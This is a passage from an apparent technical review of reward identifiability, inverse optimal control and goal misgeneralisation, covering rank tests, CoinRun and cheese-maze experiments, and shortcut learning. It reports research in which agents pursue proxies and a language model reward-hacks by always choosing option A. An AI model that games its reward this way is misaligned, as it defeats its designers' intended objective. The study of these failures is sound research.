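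In *potential shaping*, we choose a number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along any path these additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, which the agent cannot change. Reward B is reward A after shaping with γ = 0.9, using Φ = −10 for room 1 and Φ = 0 for room 2. The additions depend on γ, so they no longer cancel for an agent with a different discount factor. This is why the two rewards led to different behaviour at γ = 0.5.

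The last row of the table concerns rewards that depend on where an action leads. Reward B could give the agent 10 points either for trying the door of room 1 or for getting through it. If the door always opens, the agent behaves the same either way. If the door sticks half the time, however, an agent that earns 10 points for each try does best to keep trying. An agent that earns 10 for getting through and 1 for still being in room 1 afterwards remains indifferent between trying the door and staying when γ = 0.9.

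Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*. It alters the rewards for particular next states but preserves their average under the original dynamics. They prove that if an action's next-state probabilities differ in a new environment, then for any value you choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives that action that average reward in the new environment. The results on multiple environments avoid this problem by assuming that an action in a given state earns the same average reward in all of them. This assumption is natural when only the discount factor varies, but questionable when the dynamics vary and the reward depends on the next state.

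### What a second environment adds

Suppose the observer watches two agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or different dynamics. The formula for r(s, a) then expresses that reward in two ways, one using each agent's V. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, or |S|·|A| equations in 2|S| unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to an added constant if the two environments differ enough for these equations to determine V up to a constant.

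Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T₁ be the table of next-state probabilities in the first environment and T₂ the one in the second. Put I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, and stack the resulting blocks for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank

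2|S| − 1.

The rank is the number of independent directions in which the equations constrain the 2|S| unknowns. One direction always stays free, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in an endless task, so the required rank is 2|S| − 1. Any other free direction is a real ambiguity, like the one with a zero eigenvalue in the coin example. With three environments, the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

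If the two environments have the same dynamics and differ only in their discount factors, the test is simpler. It uses a matrix made by subtracting every other action's next-state table from the first action's and stacking the differences. This matrix must have rank |S| − 1, which is 1 for the two rooms. The table for "stay" minus the table for "swap" has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second row is the first with its signs reversed, so the rank is 1 and the condition holds.

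We can check this by recovering reward B from behaviour. The observer sees even odds at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the agent leaves room 1 and stays in room 2 with a probability of 98 per cent each, and the logarithm of the odds is 4. Let D be the value of room 1 minus the value of room 2 for the first agent, and D′ the same difference for the second. The reward for staying in room 1 minus the reward for staying in room 2 is then

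0.1·D = −4 + 0.5·D′,

and the same difference for swapping is

1.9·D = 4 + 1.5·D′.

The only solution is D = D′ = 10, so staying earns 1 more in room 1 than in room 2, and swapping earns 19 more, as in the table for reward B. By the original formula, swapping earns 9 more than staying in room 1. This determines all the rewards, except for a constant added to every one of them. If the second agent had also shown even odds, the −4 and the 4 would both have been zero, and the solution would have been D = D′ = 0, which is reward A.

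Suppose the two actions are instead a red button and a blue button that both swap rooms. The two next-state tables are identical, so their difference is zero and the rank is 0. The agent's behaviour still shows which button earns more in each room, and by how much. But the agent changes rooms whichever button it presses, so its choices don't show how good one room is compared with the other, and watching agents with other discount factors would not reveal this either.

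In practice the rank condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 for every pair. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares when the environments differed only in how often the agent slipped to a neighbouring square. Cao and colleagues gave their fitting program the behaviour of a second agent, whose discount factor was 0.25 instead of 0.95. The program then recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as with the first agent alone.

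Random environments are a favourable case, though, because real training environments share features that their designers built in. The rank is also very sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics.

A more serious limitation for trained programs is that both papers assume each agent acts optimally in its own environment. A person can adapt to a new building, but a network with fixed weights keeps the policy it learned in the old environment, so its behaviour in a new one may reflect that policy as much as its objective. Engineers could retrain it in the second environment, but that might change the objective they are trying to measure. No human demonstrator acts exactly like an entropy-regularised agent. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if a different strictly curved bonus replaces entropy, but leave open whether that flexibility is enough to describe real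 people.

### Variables that the agent cannot influence

No number of environments is enough to identify a reward function if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, one that changes independently of everything the agent does, such as the weather. Suppose an agent earns five extra points on every sunny day. It collects the same number of these points on average whatever it does, so they don't affect its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified in such cases, even up to a constant, however many agents are observed and even if the weather differs between environments.

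One test used an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, giving 400 states, so identifying the reward function from two environments required a rank of 799. The actual rank was 552, so the two environments were not enough to identify it.

They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: the firm's sales, its remaining capital and its investment. This left only the two value functions and three weights unknown. The rank for this smaller problem was 803, equal to the number of unknowns, so even the constant was now identifiable. This was mostly because the assumption ruled out any reward for productivity itself.

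Ambiguity about the reward attached to a variable does no harm while the agent can't influence that variable, but it can matter if deployment gives the agent control over it. For example, a bonus for sunshine doesn't affect how a gardening robot behaves, but it might affect the behaviour of a machine that can seed clouds.

### Deadlines, and objectives in linear systems

If a task never ends, behaviour in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward function. A deadline can remove this ambiguity, because the agent's behaviour changes as time runs out. Suppose the agent in the two rooms makes two decisions and earns nothing afterwards. Only the immediate reward matters for the last decision, so how often the agent stays or swaps in each room reveals the difference in reward between those actions. The first decision also depends on which room is better for making the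 last one, so the frequencies of the first choices reveal how the rooms compare. Together, these differences determine the reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that don't change over time. The observer must know the final reward, if there is one, and the agent must be able to reach every state by the last decision. Different sequences of actions must also divide the agent's time among the states in enough independent ways.

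Control engineers use deadlines in the same way. Their name for recovering a controller's costs from its behaviour is *inverse optimal control*, and they have studied it most for linear systems with quadratic costs. Zhang and Ringh (2022), in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, consider a system with n state variables and known dynamics,

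x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + d + noise,

where x is the state, u the control and d a constant drift. The agent minimises the expected sum of

½xᵀQx + qᵀx + ½uᵀu

over a limited number of time steps. The observer wants to find Q and q. Fixing the cost of control at ½uᵀu sets the units, so a change of scale can no longer hide in the answer.

Persistent excitation has a direct counterpart for objectives. Zhang and Ringh treat the starting state and the task length as the inputs of an experiment, and the observed path as its output. They show that the states vary in every direction at every time step if the system is controllable, the starting states extend in every direction, and some of the tasks cover at least n + 1 points in time. The test is again that a second-moment matrix has no zero eigenvalue. Q and q are then identifiable, and the estimates approach the true values as the number of observed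 trials grows, even with noisy measurements.

A cart on a track shows what each condition does. Its state is its position and velocity. A push changes the velocity at the next step, and the new velocity changes the position one step after that. The last push before the deadline can affect only the final velocity, so it reveals nothing about how much the agent values ending up further along the track. The push before it also affects the final position. With two state variables, n + 1 is three points in time, which allows exactly these two pushes.

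The starting states matter because the agent's push is a weighted sum of position and velocity. If there is no noise, drift or linear cost, and every trial starts at rest and to the right of the target, all the paths are scaled copies of one another, so the observer sees only one combination of the two weights at each step.

A reward can sometimes be identified even when the task has no deadline. For endless tasks with a single state variable, Cao and colleagues show that the behaviour of two agents with different discount factors always identifies a quadratic reward up to a constant.

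The observer may not know the dynamics either. In *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, Yu and Ni (2026) recover the dynamics and the costs from the same paths, including for machines with fewer controls than state variables. The agent's control is −K(t)x, so the state changes at the rate (A − B·K(t))x. K varies over time because the deadline is approaching. If K were constant, the observer would learn only the combination A − BK. For example, in one dimension with K = 2, the systems A = 1, B = 1 and A = 3, B = 2 both give A − BK = −1. When K drops to 1, the values are 0 and 1, so the observer can tell the two systems apart.

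Yu and Ni use three numbers to measure how well this works. The first is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the states, much like the excitation level. The second is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how K varies. The third measures how clearly a difference in costs would show up in the behaviour. The data identify both the dynamics and the costs up to scale if the last two numbers are positive, the starting states span every direction, and the cost at the deadline is a known multiple of the running cost. As any of the three numbers approaches zero, the guaranteed accuracy worsens quickly, just as the estimate of w1 − w2 did when the coin and the right-hand end rarely disagreed.

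### Testing a list of candidate features

In many applications the observer starts with a list of features that the agent might be pursuing and asks how much weight each one has. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, devised a test that needs only a segment of the agent's path. They combine the known dynamics, the observed segment and the k candidate features into a *recovery matrix*. Its unknowns are the k weights and n further numbers, which summarise how costs after the end of the segment depend on the state there. If the matrix has rank

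k + n − 1,

the segment determines the weights up to scale, and irrelevant features get a weight of zero.

Under a mild condition on the dynamics, a longer segment never lowers the rank and may raise it. But Jin and colleagues also prove that if two different combinations of the candidates explain the whole path, the rank stays below k + n − 1 however long the observer watches. This would happen if the candidates included both the coin and the right-hand end of the level, and the observer saw only the original CoinRun levels. A rank of k + n means that no weighting of the candidates explains the path, so the list is incomplete.

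The number of observations needed also depends on which part of the path the observer sees. Jin and colleagues simulated a system with two state variables, one control and three cost features. Four observations could in principle have been enough, but their method needed about twenty because the system soon settled, and observations of a system at rest provide no information about its costs. Earlier methods, which ignored the unseen future, needed 25 observations when starting from the first time step and 60 when starting from the third.

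When an agent always takes the best action, each choice gives only an inequality that the reward function must satisfy. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such inequalities to show how ambiguity depends on the environment. In the CoinRun example, the two features are the coin, with weight w1, and the right-hand end, with weight w2. In the original levels the agent reaches both rather than neither, so w1 + w2 ≥ 0, which leaves half of all possible weight pairs. More levels of the same kind only repeat this inequality.

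Now suppose that in some levels the agent can reach the coin or the right-hand end, but not both, and that it picks the coin. Then w1 ≥ w2, which cuts the remaining region in half. The pair (1, 0) fits, but so do (1, ½) and (1, −½). In other levels, the agent could collect the coin and then choose whether to go on to the right-hand end. If it sometimes goes on and sometimes stops, both options must be equally good, so w2 = 0.

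Larian and colleagues conclude that resolving such ambiguity often requires more environments rather than more feedback in the same one, and propose a way to select them. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights more than other kinds of feedback did, since one demonstration implies that the chosen path beats many alternatives. With unlimited feedback from one environment, comparisons between paths narrowed the weights more than demonstrations did, because a teacher can compare paths that no good demonstrator would take.

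Mistakes in such comparisons can help identify the reward function. Skalse and colleagues point out that error-free comparisons reveal only which path is better. If people make more mistakes when two paths are close in value, the error rate also reveals how much better one path is. This works only if their mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

### Identifying a reward only as far as deployment requires

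Partial knowledge of a reward function can be enough, as it can for the control systems that van Waarde and colleagues study. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, an application tolerates the ambiguity in the data if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that application.

Rolland and colleagues provide a test for whether every reward that fits two observed agents also produces optimal behaviour in a third environment. The test adds a third agent, acting optimally in the new environment, to the rank calculation. This introduces |S| new unknowns, the values of the states in that environment. The rewards transfer if and only if the rank rises by exactly |S|. If it rises by more, the third agent's behaviour would rule out some of the rewards that fit the first two, and at least one of those leads to worse behaviour in the new environment.

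The world with two buttons passes this test. Nobody can tell how good one room is compared with the other, but an agent with those buttons never needs to know this, whatever its discount factor. The investment model also passed. The firm's behaviour in two environments with small random changes in productivity did not identify the reward, but it was enough to predict the firm's optimal behaviour when the changes were at least 15 times as large.

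In another experiment, Rolland and colleagues added wind to a grid, which also pushed the agent one square in a random direction at each step. The agent's actions did not affect the wind, so the reward was never identifiable. Each additional agent with a different wind pattern narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four agents, after which further agents added nothing. A reward that fitted the behaviour of those four agents also gave the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of them had experienced.

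When transfer fails, the rank test does not measure how large the resulting loss could be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) provide such a measure in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Most existing methods pick one reward from the set that fits the data and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the policy whose worst loss over all the rewards in that set is smallest. That loss measures how uninformative the data are for the task.

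The two rooms can illustrate this if we leave out the bonus for variety. Let reward C be reward B with every sign reversed, so it also gives even odds at γ = 0.9. Suppose the observer has narrowed the possibilities to B and C, and the agent starts in room 1. If the agent will be deployed with γ = 0.9, every policy is equally good under either reward, so the worst-case loss is zero. With γ = 0.5, the best plan under B is to leave at once and stay in room 2, which is worth 10, while staying in room 1 forever is worth 2. Under C, the best plan is to stay in room 1. Either plan loses 8 if the other reward is the true one. Staying for one step and then leaving loses 4 under either reward, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. The same observations are therefore sufficient for deployment at γ = 0.9 but leave a worst-case loss of at least 4 at γ = 0.5.

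If the worst case is unacceptable, an engineer can look for more data or decide not to deploy the agent. But both the transfer test and the worst-case calculation require a description of the deployment environment in advance. If nobody knows where the agent will be deployed, the engineer can only run them on a list of plausible environments, and the results don't cover environments missing from that list.

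## How often distinguishing cases must appear in training

The rank tests in the previous section have yes-or-no answers. In the two-feature version of CoinRun, exact rewards from two episodes determine both weights, as long as the coin and the right-hand end agree in one episode and disagree in the other. Training rarely uses data this efficiently. It stops when the score is high enough or the budget runs out, and by then an agent that fails only in rare situations may have a high score. Designers therefore need to know how common distinguishing cases must be before an agent that follows the proxy loses too much reward.

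### A policy can be good enough and still follow the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues answer part of this question for tasks made up of many *levels*, such as mazes with different layouts. They define a level as non-distinguishing if following the proxy perfectly loses no reward under the intended objective, and as distinguishing if it can lose more than C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The ambiguous environments that Friedl and colleagues describe correspond roughly to α = 0.

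The theory allows for imperfect training. Results in every level lie between 0 and 1, and training may output any policy whose average result on the training levels is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Theorem 1 of the paper concerns the case where

α ≤ ε.

Training may then output a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible result there on the intended objective.

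The proof constructs such a policy. The policy acts optimally under the proxy in every level, and in distinguishing levels it chooses proxy-optimal behavior that does badly under the intended objective. By definition, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. In a distinguishing level it loses at most 1, because results lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

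For example, suppose 1 per cent of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, with ε = 0.02 and C = 0.9. The policy comes within 0.01 of the best training score but loses more than 0.9 in deployment.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. An α above ε also doesn't necessarily rule out the proxy, because following it may lose much less than 1 per distinguishing level. If the average loss on those levels is L, the policy stays within the tolerance whenever αL ≤ ε.

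L can vary widely even within one maze. In the paper's cheese mazes, a mouse that reaches the cheese on step d scores 0.999 to the power d − 1, and a mouse that never reaches it scores 0. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the proxy is to visit a certain corner. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there loses 0.98. A mouse that visits the corner first and then fetches the cheese, taking 30 extra steps, loses only 0.03. If α is 10 per cent, staying in the corner lowers the average training score by about 0.1, while the detour lowers it by 0.003.

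A policy can also follow the proxy in only some of the distinguishing levels. If L is 1, α is 10 per cent and ε is 0.01, it can do so in a tenth of them and still pass. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained agents for this on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with a higher α found the cheese in more positions, but some still missed it in certain positions.

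### Tolerance in the two-feature example

Here q is the share of episodes in which the coin and the right-hand end disagree, so it corresponds to α. The pure proxy has a mean squared error of 4q, so training that stops once the error is below 0.05 can stop at the pure proxy whenever q is below 1.25 per cent.

Training data can rule out the pure proxy but still allow other weights that rank the outcomes the wrong way round. At q = 2 per cent, the pure proxy's error is 0.08, which is too high, but the weights (¼, ¾) have an error of only 0.045. A reward model with these weights scores an episode at −½ if the agent reaches only the coin and at +½ if it reaches only the right-hand end.

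Of the weight pairs that rank the right-hand end at least as high as the coin, (½, ½) fits best, with an error of exactly q. Excluding every such pair at a tolerance of 0.05 therefore requires the features to disagree in more than 5 per cent of episodes, four times the share needed to exclude the pure proxy.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the training levels, and tested them on levels where the coin was always placed at random. They counted how often an agent missed the coin and went to the end of the level. They also counted how often agents died or got stuck in the training levels, which would indicate a lack of skill.

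An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end missed it somewhat less often than that, which means they weren't completely indifferent to it. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels (2,000 levels in the usual training set of 100,000) greatly reduced the failures, and more randomisation reduced them further.

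Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between zero and 2 per cent, so the 2 per cent figure is not a threshold. The true share of distinguishing levels is also slightly lower, because a randomly placed coin may lie where an agent running right would touch it anyway.

In a second experiment, the agent was a mouse searching a maze for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

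This is surprising if only the share of distinguishing levels matters. Once the region covers more than a few squares, the cheese is seldom in the exact corner, so a mouse that goes to the corner and stops there fails in most levels. But these levels don't rule out the similar habit of heading for the corner and then looking for cheese nearby. If the cheese is three squares from the corner and no walls are in the way, going via the corner adds at most six steps. With the discount factor of 0.999 that both papers used, six extra steps reduce the reward by about 0.6 per cent.

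Abdel Sadek and colleagues found something similar when they varied the size of the region where the cheese could be placed, but only in the distinguishing part of the training mixture. Whatever the size of the region, agents trained in the ordinary way did badly on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Distinguishing cases therefore have to be varied as well as frequent, as the excitation conditions suggest.

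### Thresholds in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games on a 13-by-13 grid to find out how small a share of distinguishing levels is too small. For each game, they mixed levels from two generators, one that produced mostly distinguishing levels and one that produced non-distinguishing levels. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with further runs at 0 and 100 per cent. The table shows the results for *domain randomisation*, the standard method of training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

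| Game | Rewarded for | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share at which training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10 per cent |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1 per cent |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10 per cent |

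Each key opens one chest, so a mouse needs at most three keys in a level with three chests. The second game adapts an earlier maze by Langosco and colleagues in which colour and shape no longer occurred together.

Below these shares, the agents scored well in non-distinguishing levels and badly in distinguishing ones. To check whether the agents were simply incompetent in the distinguishing levels, the researchers also scored them by the proxy, which had never been used in training. In the two cheese games, agents that missed the cheese reached the corner or the dish. In the third game, the agents carried more keys on average. So the agents could still navigate the distinguishing levels, but they did so to pursue the proxy.

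The thresholds are approximate. In the games with a threshold of about 10 per cent, 10 per cent was the highest share tested below 100 per cent. The generators also misclassified some levels. For example, in about 7 per cent of the supposedly distinguishing levels of Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so those levels gave it no reason to prefer the cheese to the corner.

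Training failed below the thresholds even though it included plenty of distinguishing levels. In the two cheese games, training lasted 200 million steps, with 256 mazes running in parallel and a new batch after every 128 steps. The agent therefore saw about 1.5 million levels, including about 15,000 distinguishing ones when their share was 1 per cent. In the two-feature example with noisy rewards, about twenty disagreements were enough to tell the intended objective from the pure proxy. The 15,000 levels in Cheese in the Corner provided ample evidence about the objective, but ordinary training still did not produce the intended behaviour. Regret-based training, which concentrates on levels where the agent falls far short of the best result, succeeded in the same game at 1 per cent.

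In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough for a large improvement, but training also differed from the cheese experiments in other ways. The CoinRun agents saw images and trained repeatedly on a fixed set of levels, and their learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, was ten times as high. The result therefore doesn't show that coins are easier to learn about than cheese.

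### Trading frequency against training time

Longer training should lower the tolerance, because the agent gets closer to the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish. When 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing cases, agents still pursued the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped with further training. Longer training helped less as this share fell. Even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomisation did worse than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

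The scoring rule suggests why it is so difficult to learn from very small shares of distinguishing levels. A mouse that misses the cheese in 0.1 per cent of levels loses about as much, on average, as one that wastes one step in every level. Training therefore has to bring the agent within about one step of perfect navigation before its score can rule out the proxy. At 1 per cent, a mouse that misses the cheese loses about as much as one that wastes ten steps per level. That is a substantial loss in a small maze, yet agents in Cheese in the Corner still went to the corner. The scoring rule may therefore be only part of the explanation, and the order in which networks learn may be another.

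LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a simple classification task in which the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so a network must combine them to learn the rule. A third input provides a shortcut because, on its own, it matches the label in all but a share q of examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and relying on it then slows learning of the correct rule. If q shrinks fast enough as the number of irrelevant inputs grows, the network still follows the shortcut after seeing as much data as it would need to learn the rule without the shortcut.

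For larger q, they calculate how long the correct rule takes to catch up in an idealised version with a single artificial neuron. The neuron first relies on the shortcut until its confidence matches the shortcut's reliability, 1 − q. The examples where the shortcut is right then have small remaining errors of q each, while the exceptions have large errors of 1 − q. Weighted by their frequencies, the two groups push equally hard. On the shortcut their pushes cancel, but on the correct rule they add up to 2q(1 − q). Multiplying by a factor for the size of the neuron's weights gives the growth rate of the correct rule,

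R = 2q(1 − q)·log((1 − q)/q).

The table gives R for three values of q, and the time the rule needs to overtake the shortcut if its initial strength is 0.01.

| Share of exceptions, q | Growth rate R | Time to overtake the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.40 | 13 |
| 1 per cent | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.014 | 404 |

The units of time are arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. Making the exceptions ten times rarer multiplies the training time by four to seven. In this idealised case, any positive share of exceptions is eventually enough, but with a fixed training budget the share must be above some threshold. For example, a training run of length 30 would succeed with 10 per cent exceptions and fail with 1 per cent. This matches the general pattern in the mazes, though the calculation concerns labelled examples and not an agent that has to find its own rewards.

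Earlier experiments on similar tasks also found a threshold. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on an unlimited supply of new examples and varied how often a shortcut agreed with the true feature. The time to learn the true feature hardly changed until the agreement passed a certain level, then rose suddenly. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, but even shortcuts almost as complex as the true feature slowed learning. Even when the shortcut was right in 99 per cent of examples, the networks eventually learned the true feature perfectly. On datasets of limited size, slower learning coincided with worse final performance.

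### Why no percentage works everywhere

No fixed share of distinguishing cases, such as 10 per cent, is enough for every training set. One reason is that, under the condition αL ≤ ε, the required share depends on the loss from following the proxy in each distinguishing case. If that loss is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.01, the share must exceed 2 per cent to exclude a policy that always follows the proxy. If the loss is only 0.05, the share must exceed 20 per cent. Keys and Chests may have needed a high share for this reason. A mouse that collects too many keys often still opens the chests, only later, so each mistake causes a smaller loss than missing the cheese.

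The threshold also depends on how easily the agent can learn the proxy. In the cheese games, the mouse receives a stack of grids, each marking where something is. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, one grid marks the cheese and six identical grids mark the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of dish grids. With one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. With more, training was much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish, even though the extra grids added no information and the levels and rewards were the same.

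The two-feature example shows how copies can have this effect. Suppose the reward model receives the coin feature once and the right-hand-end feature six times, and gradient descent starts with every weight at zero. At q = 0 all seven inputs are identical, so each gets a weight of 1/7, and the right-hand end gets 6/7 in total. When q is small but positive, the weights first approach these values and then slowly shift towards the coin. The coin takes about ten times as long to overtake the right-hand end at q = 1 per cent as at 10 per cent. With one copy of each feature, the coin has the larger weight from the start.

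*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks how habits spread when reinforcement learning favours some actions over others, and includes a small simulation of a habit that has no effect on the reward. With the reward function held fixed, the habit spread when it was positively correlated with action quality and declined when the correlation was negative. How its frequency changed also depended on how common it was at the start. A few distinguishing cases usually leave a proxy positively correlated with the reward, so the proxy can still spread early in training.

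Language models can also respond differently to the same data. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. Here α = 0, because solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. On new questions with the answers shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent right. When it was trained on shuffled answers instead, it got 82 per cent right. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems even when trained with the answer always at A.

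Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the answers shuffled, so that about three quarters of the questions were distinguishing cases. Some models recovered almost completely, but others still chose A too often. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs chose it for about 84 per cent of the questions in a small general-knowledge test. A share of distinguishing cases that would be ample from the start of training may therefore be too small to undo a proxy the model has already learned.

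When a model learns by imitating examples rather than earning rewards, there may be no sharp threshold for how often distinguishing cases must appear. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines a habit of the language model Tülu 3, which sometimes added "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part maths questions. The model learned the phrase from a subset of its training examples. When the researchers trained models on different mixtures of those examples with and without the phrase, its frequency in the models' answers varied with the mixture. Only removing every instance of the phrase from the training data reliably eliminated the habit. With rewards, by contrast, enough counterexamples can do more than make a habit less frequent, because they can make it earn less than the alternatives.

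A threshold measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to another. Designers can measure the threshold for their own setting by training several agents with different shares of distinguishing cases and testing each only on distinguishing cases, as both maze studies did. The result applies to the proxy, learner and training budget they used.

### Errors in the rare rewards

All these results depend on the assumptions that designers can include distinguishing cases in training and that the reward is correct in those cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and warn that in practice reward functions may be wrong in exactly this kind of unusual situation. They leave it to future work to find training methods that treat the intended objective as uncertain in rare cases.

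The two-feature example shows what such errors do. Suppose that in a share e of the episodes where the features disagree, the grader mistakenly rewards reaching the right-hand end instead of the coin. With enough data, the weights that fit best are then

(1 − e, e).

Which objective training favors does not depend on q, the share of training cases in which the intended objective and the proxy disagree, so adding more of these cases doesn't correct the grader's errors. If the grader is wrong in more than half of them, better training brings the model closer to the proxy.

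A grader's high overall accuracy can hide errors in the distinguishing cases. If 1 per cent of training cases are distinguishing, a grader that is right 99.5 per cent of the time could be wrong in half of them. The best fit would then be (½, ½), which is also what a small penalty on large weights produces when the training data contain no distinguishing cases.

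## Which objective a learner adopts when the data leave it open

Training ends with one set of weights, even when many others would fit the data equally well. If the data don't settle whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end, which one the network learns to pursue may depend on its starting weights, or on a penalty that the engineers added for an unrelated reason. Inductive biases come from influences like these.

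### How the tie breaks in the two-feature example

At q = 0, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, a small penalty on squared weights splits the credit equally between the two features. The learner then minimises the squared error plus the penalty,

(w1 + w2 − 1)² + μ(w1² + w2²),

where μ is a small positive number. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, so

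w1 + w2 − 1 = −μ·w1 and w1 + w2 − 1 = −μ·w2.

The two weights must therefore be equal, and each is 1/(2 + μ), or almost ½.

With equal weights, a reward model predicts 0 both for reaching only the coin and for reaching only the right-hand end. An agent that planned with this model would have no reason to prefer one to the other in levels where the two are in different places.

Without a penalty, the starting weights determine how the learner divides credit between the two features. The error depends only on w1 + w2, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and w1 − w2 keeps its initial value throughout training. How engineers encode the features also matters. If the number for the right-hand end is three times as large as the number for the coin, changing its weight reduces the error faster, so gradient descent gives the right-hand end most of the credit.

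| What differs | Final weights (coin, right end) | Predicted reward for the coin only |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Weights start at (0, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.6 |
| Right-end feature three times as large | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.8 |
| Coin feature three times as large | (0.9, 0.1) | +0.8 |

In the last two rows, the weights start at zero, and the table gives each feature's total contribution. The true reward for the coin alone is +1. All four results fit the training data perfectly. A bias towards using fewer features would rule out the results that use both features, but it would still leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) tied.

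*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* uses much the same picture of training to predict what agents will pursue. The researchers trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects, 276 in all, and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

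In the simplest version of the model, an object's value to the agent is the sum of the weights on its colour and its shape, and training raises both weights equally until the value reaches a target, say 1. After training on a red cross, "red" and "cross" each have a weight of ½. If the agent next trains on a red ring, the ring is already worth ½ because it is red. Training splits the missing ½ equally between the two features, so "red" rises to ¾ and "ring" to ¼, while "cross" stays at ½. The agent would still choose a red cross over a red ring, even though it trained on the ring last.

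The real agents showed the same tendencies. They kept valuing features from the first stage, valued a repeated feature more, and learned less about a new feature that appeared alongside a familiar one. Some features also counted for more than others, and shape usually mattered more than colour. The full model, which allows for such differences, could predict the choices of agents trained on two objects after the researchers fitted it only to agents trained on one. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order probably matters less than the red ring suggests. The researchers trained only one agent per training history, so they could not measure how much luck contributed.

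### A yellow gem or a red line

In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, colour appeared to matter more than shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, so "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" earned the same reward. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to get there.

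In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to test whether this kind of network prefers colour. They first noticed that the original set-up shrank the image the agent sees, which erased lines about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem.

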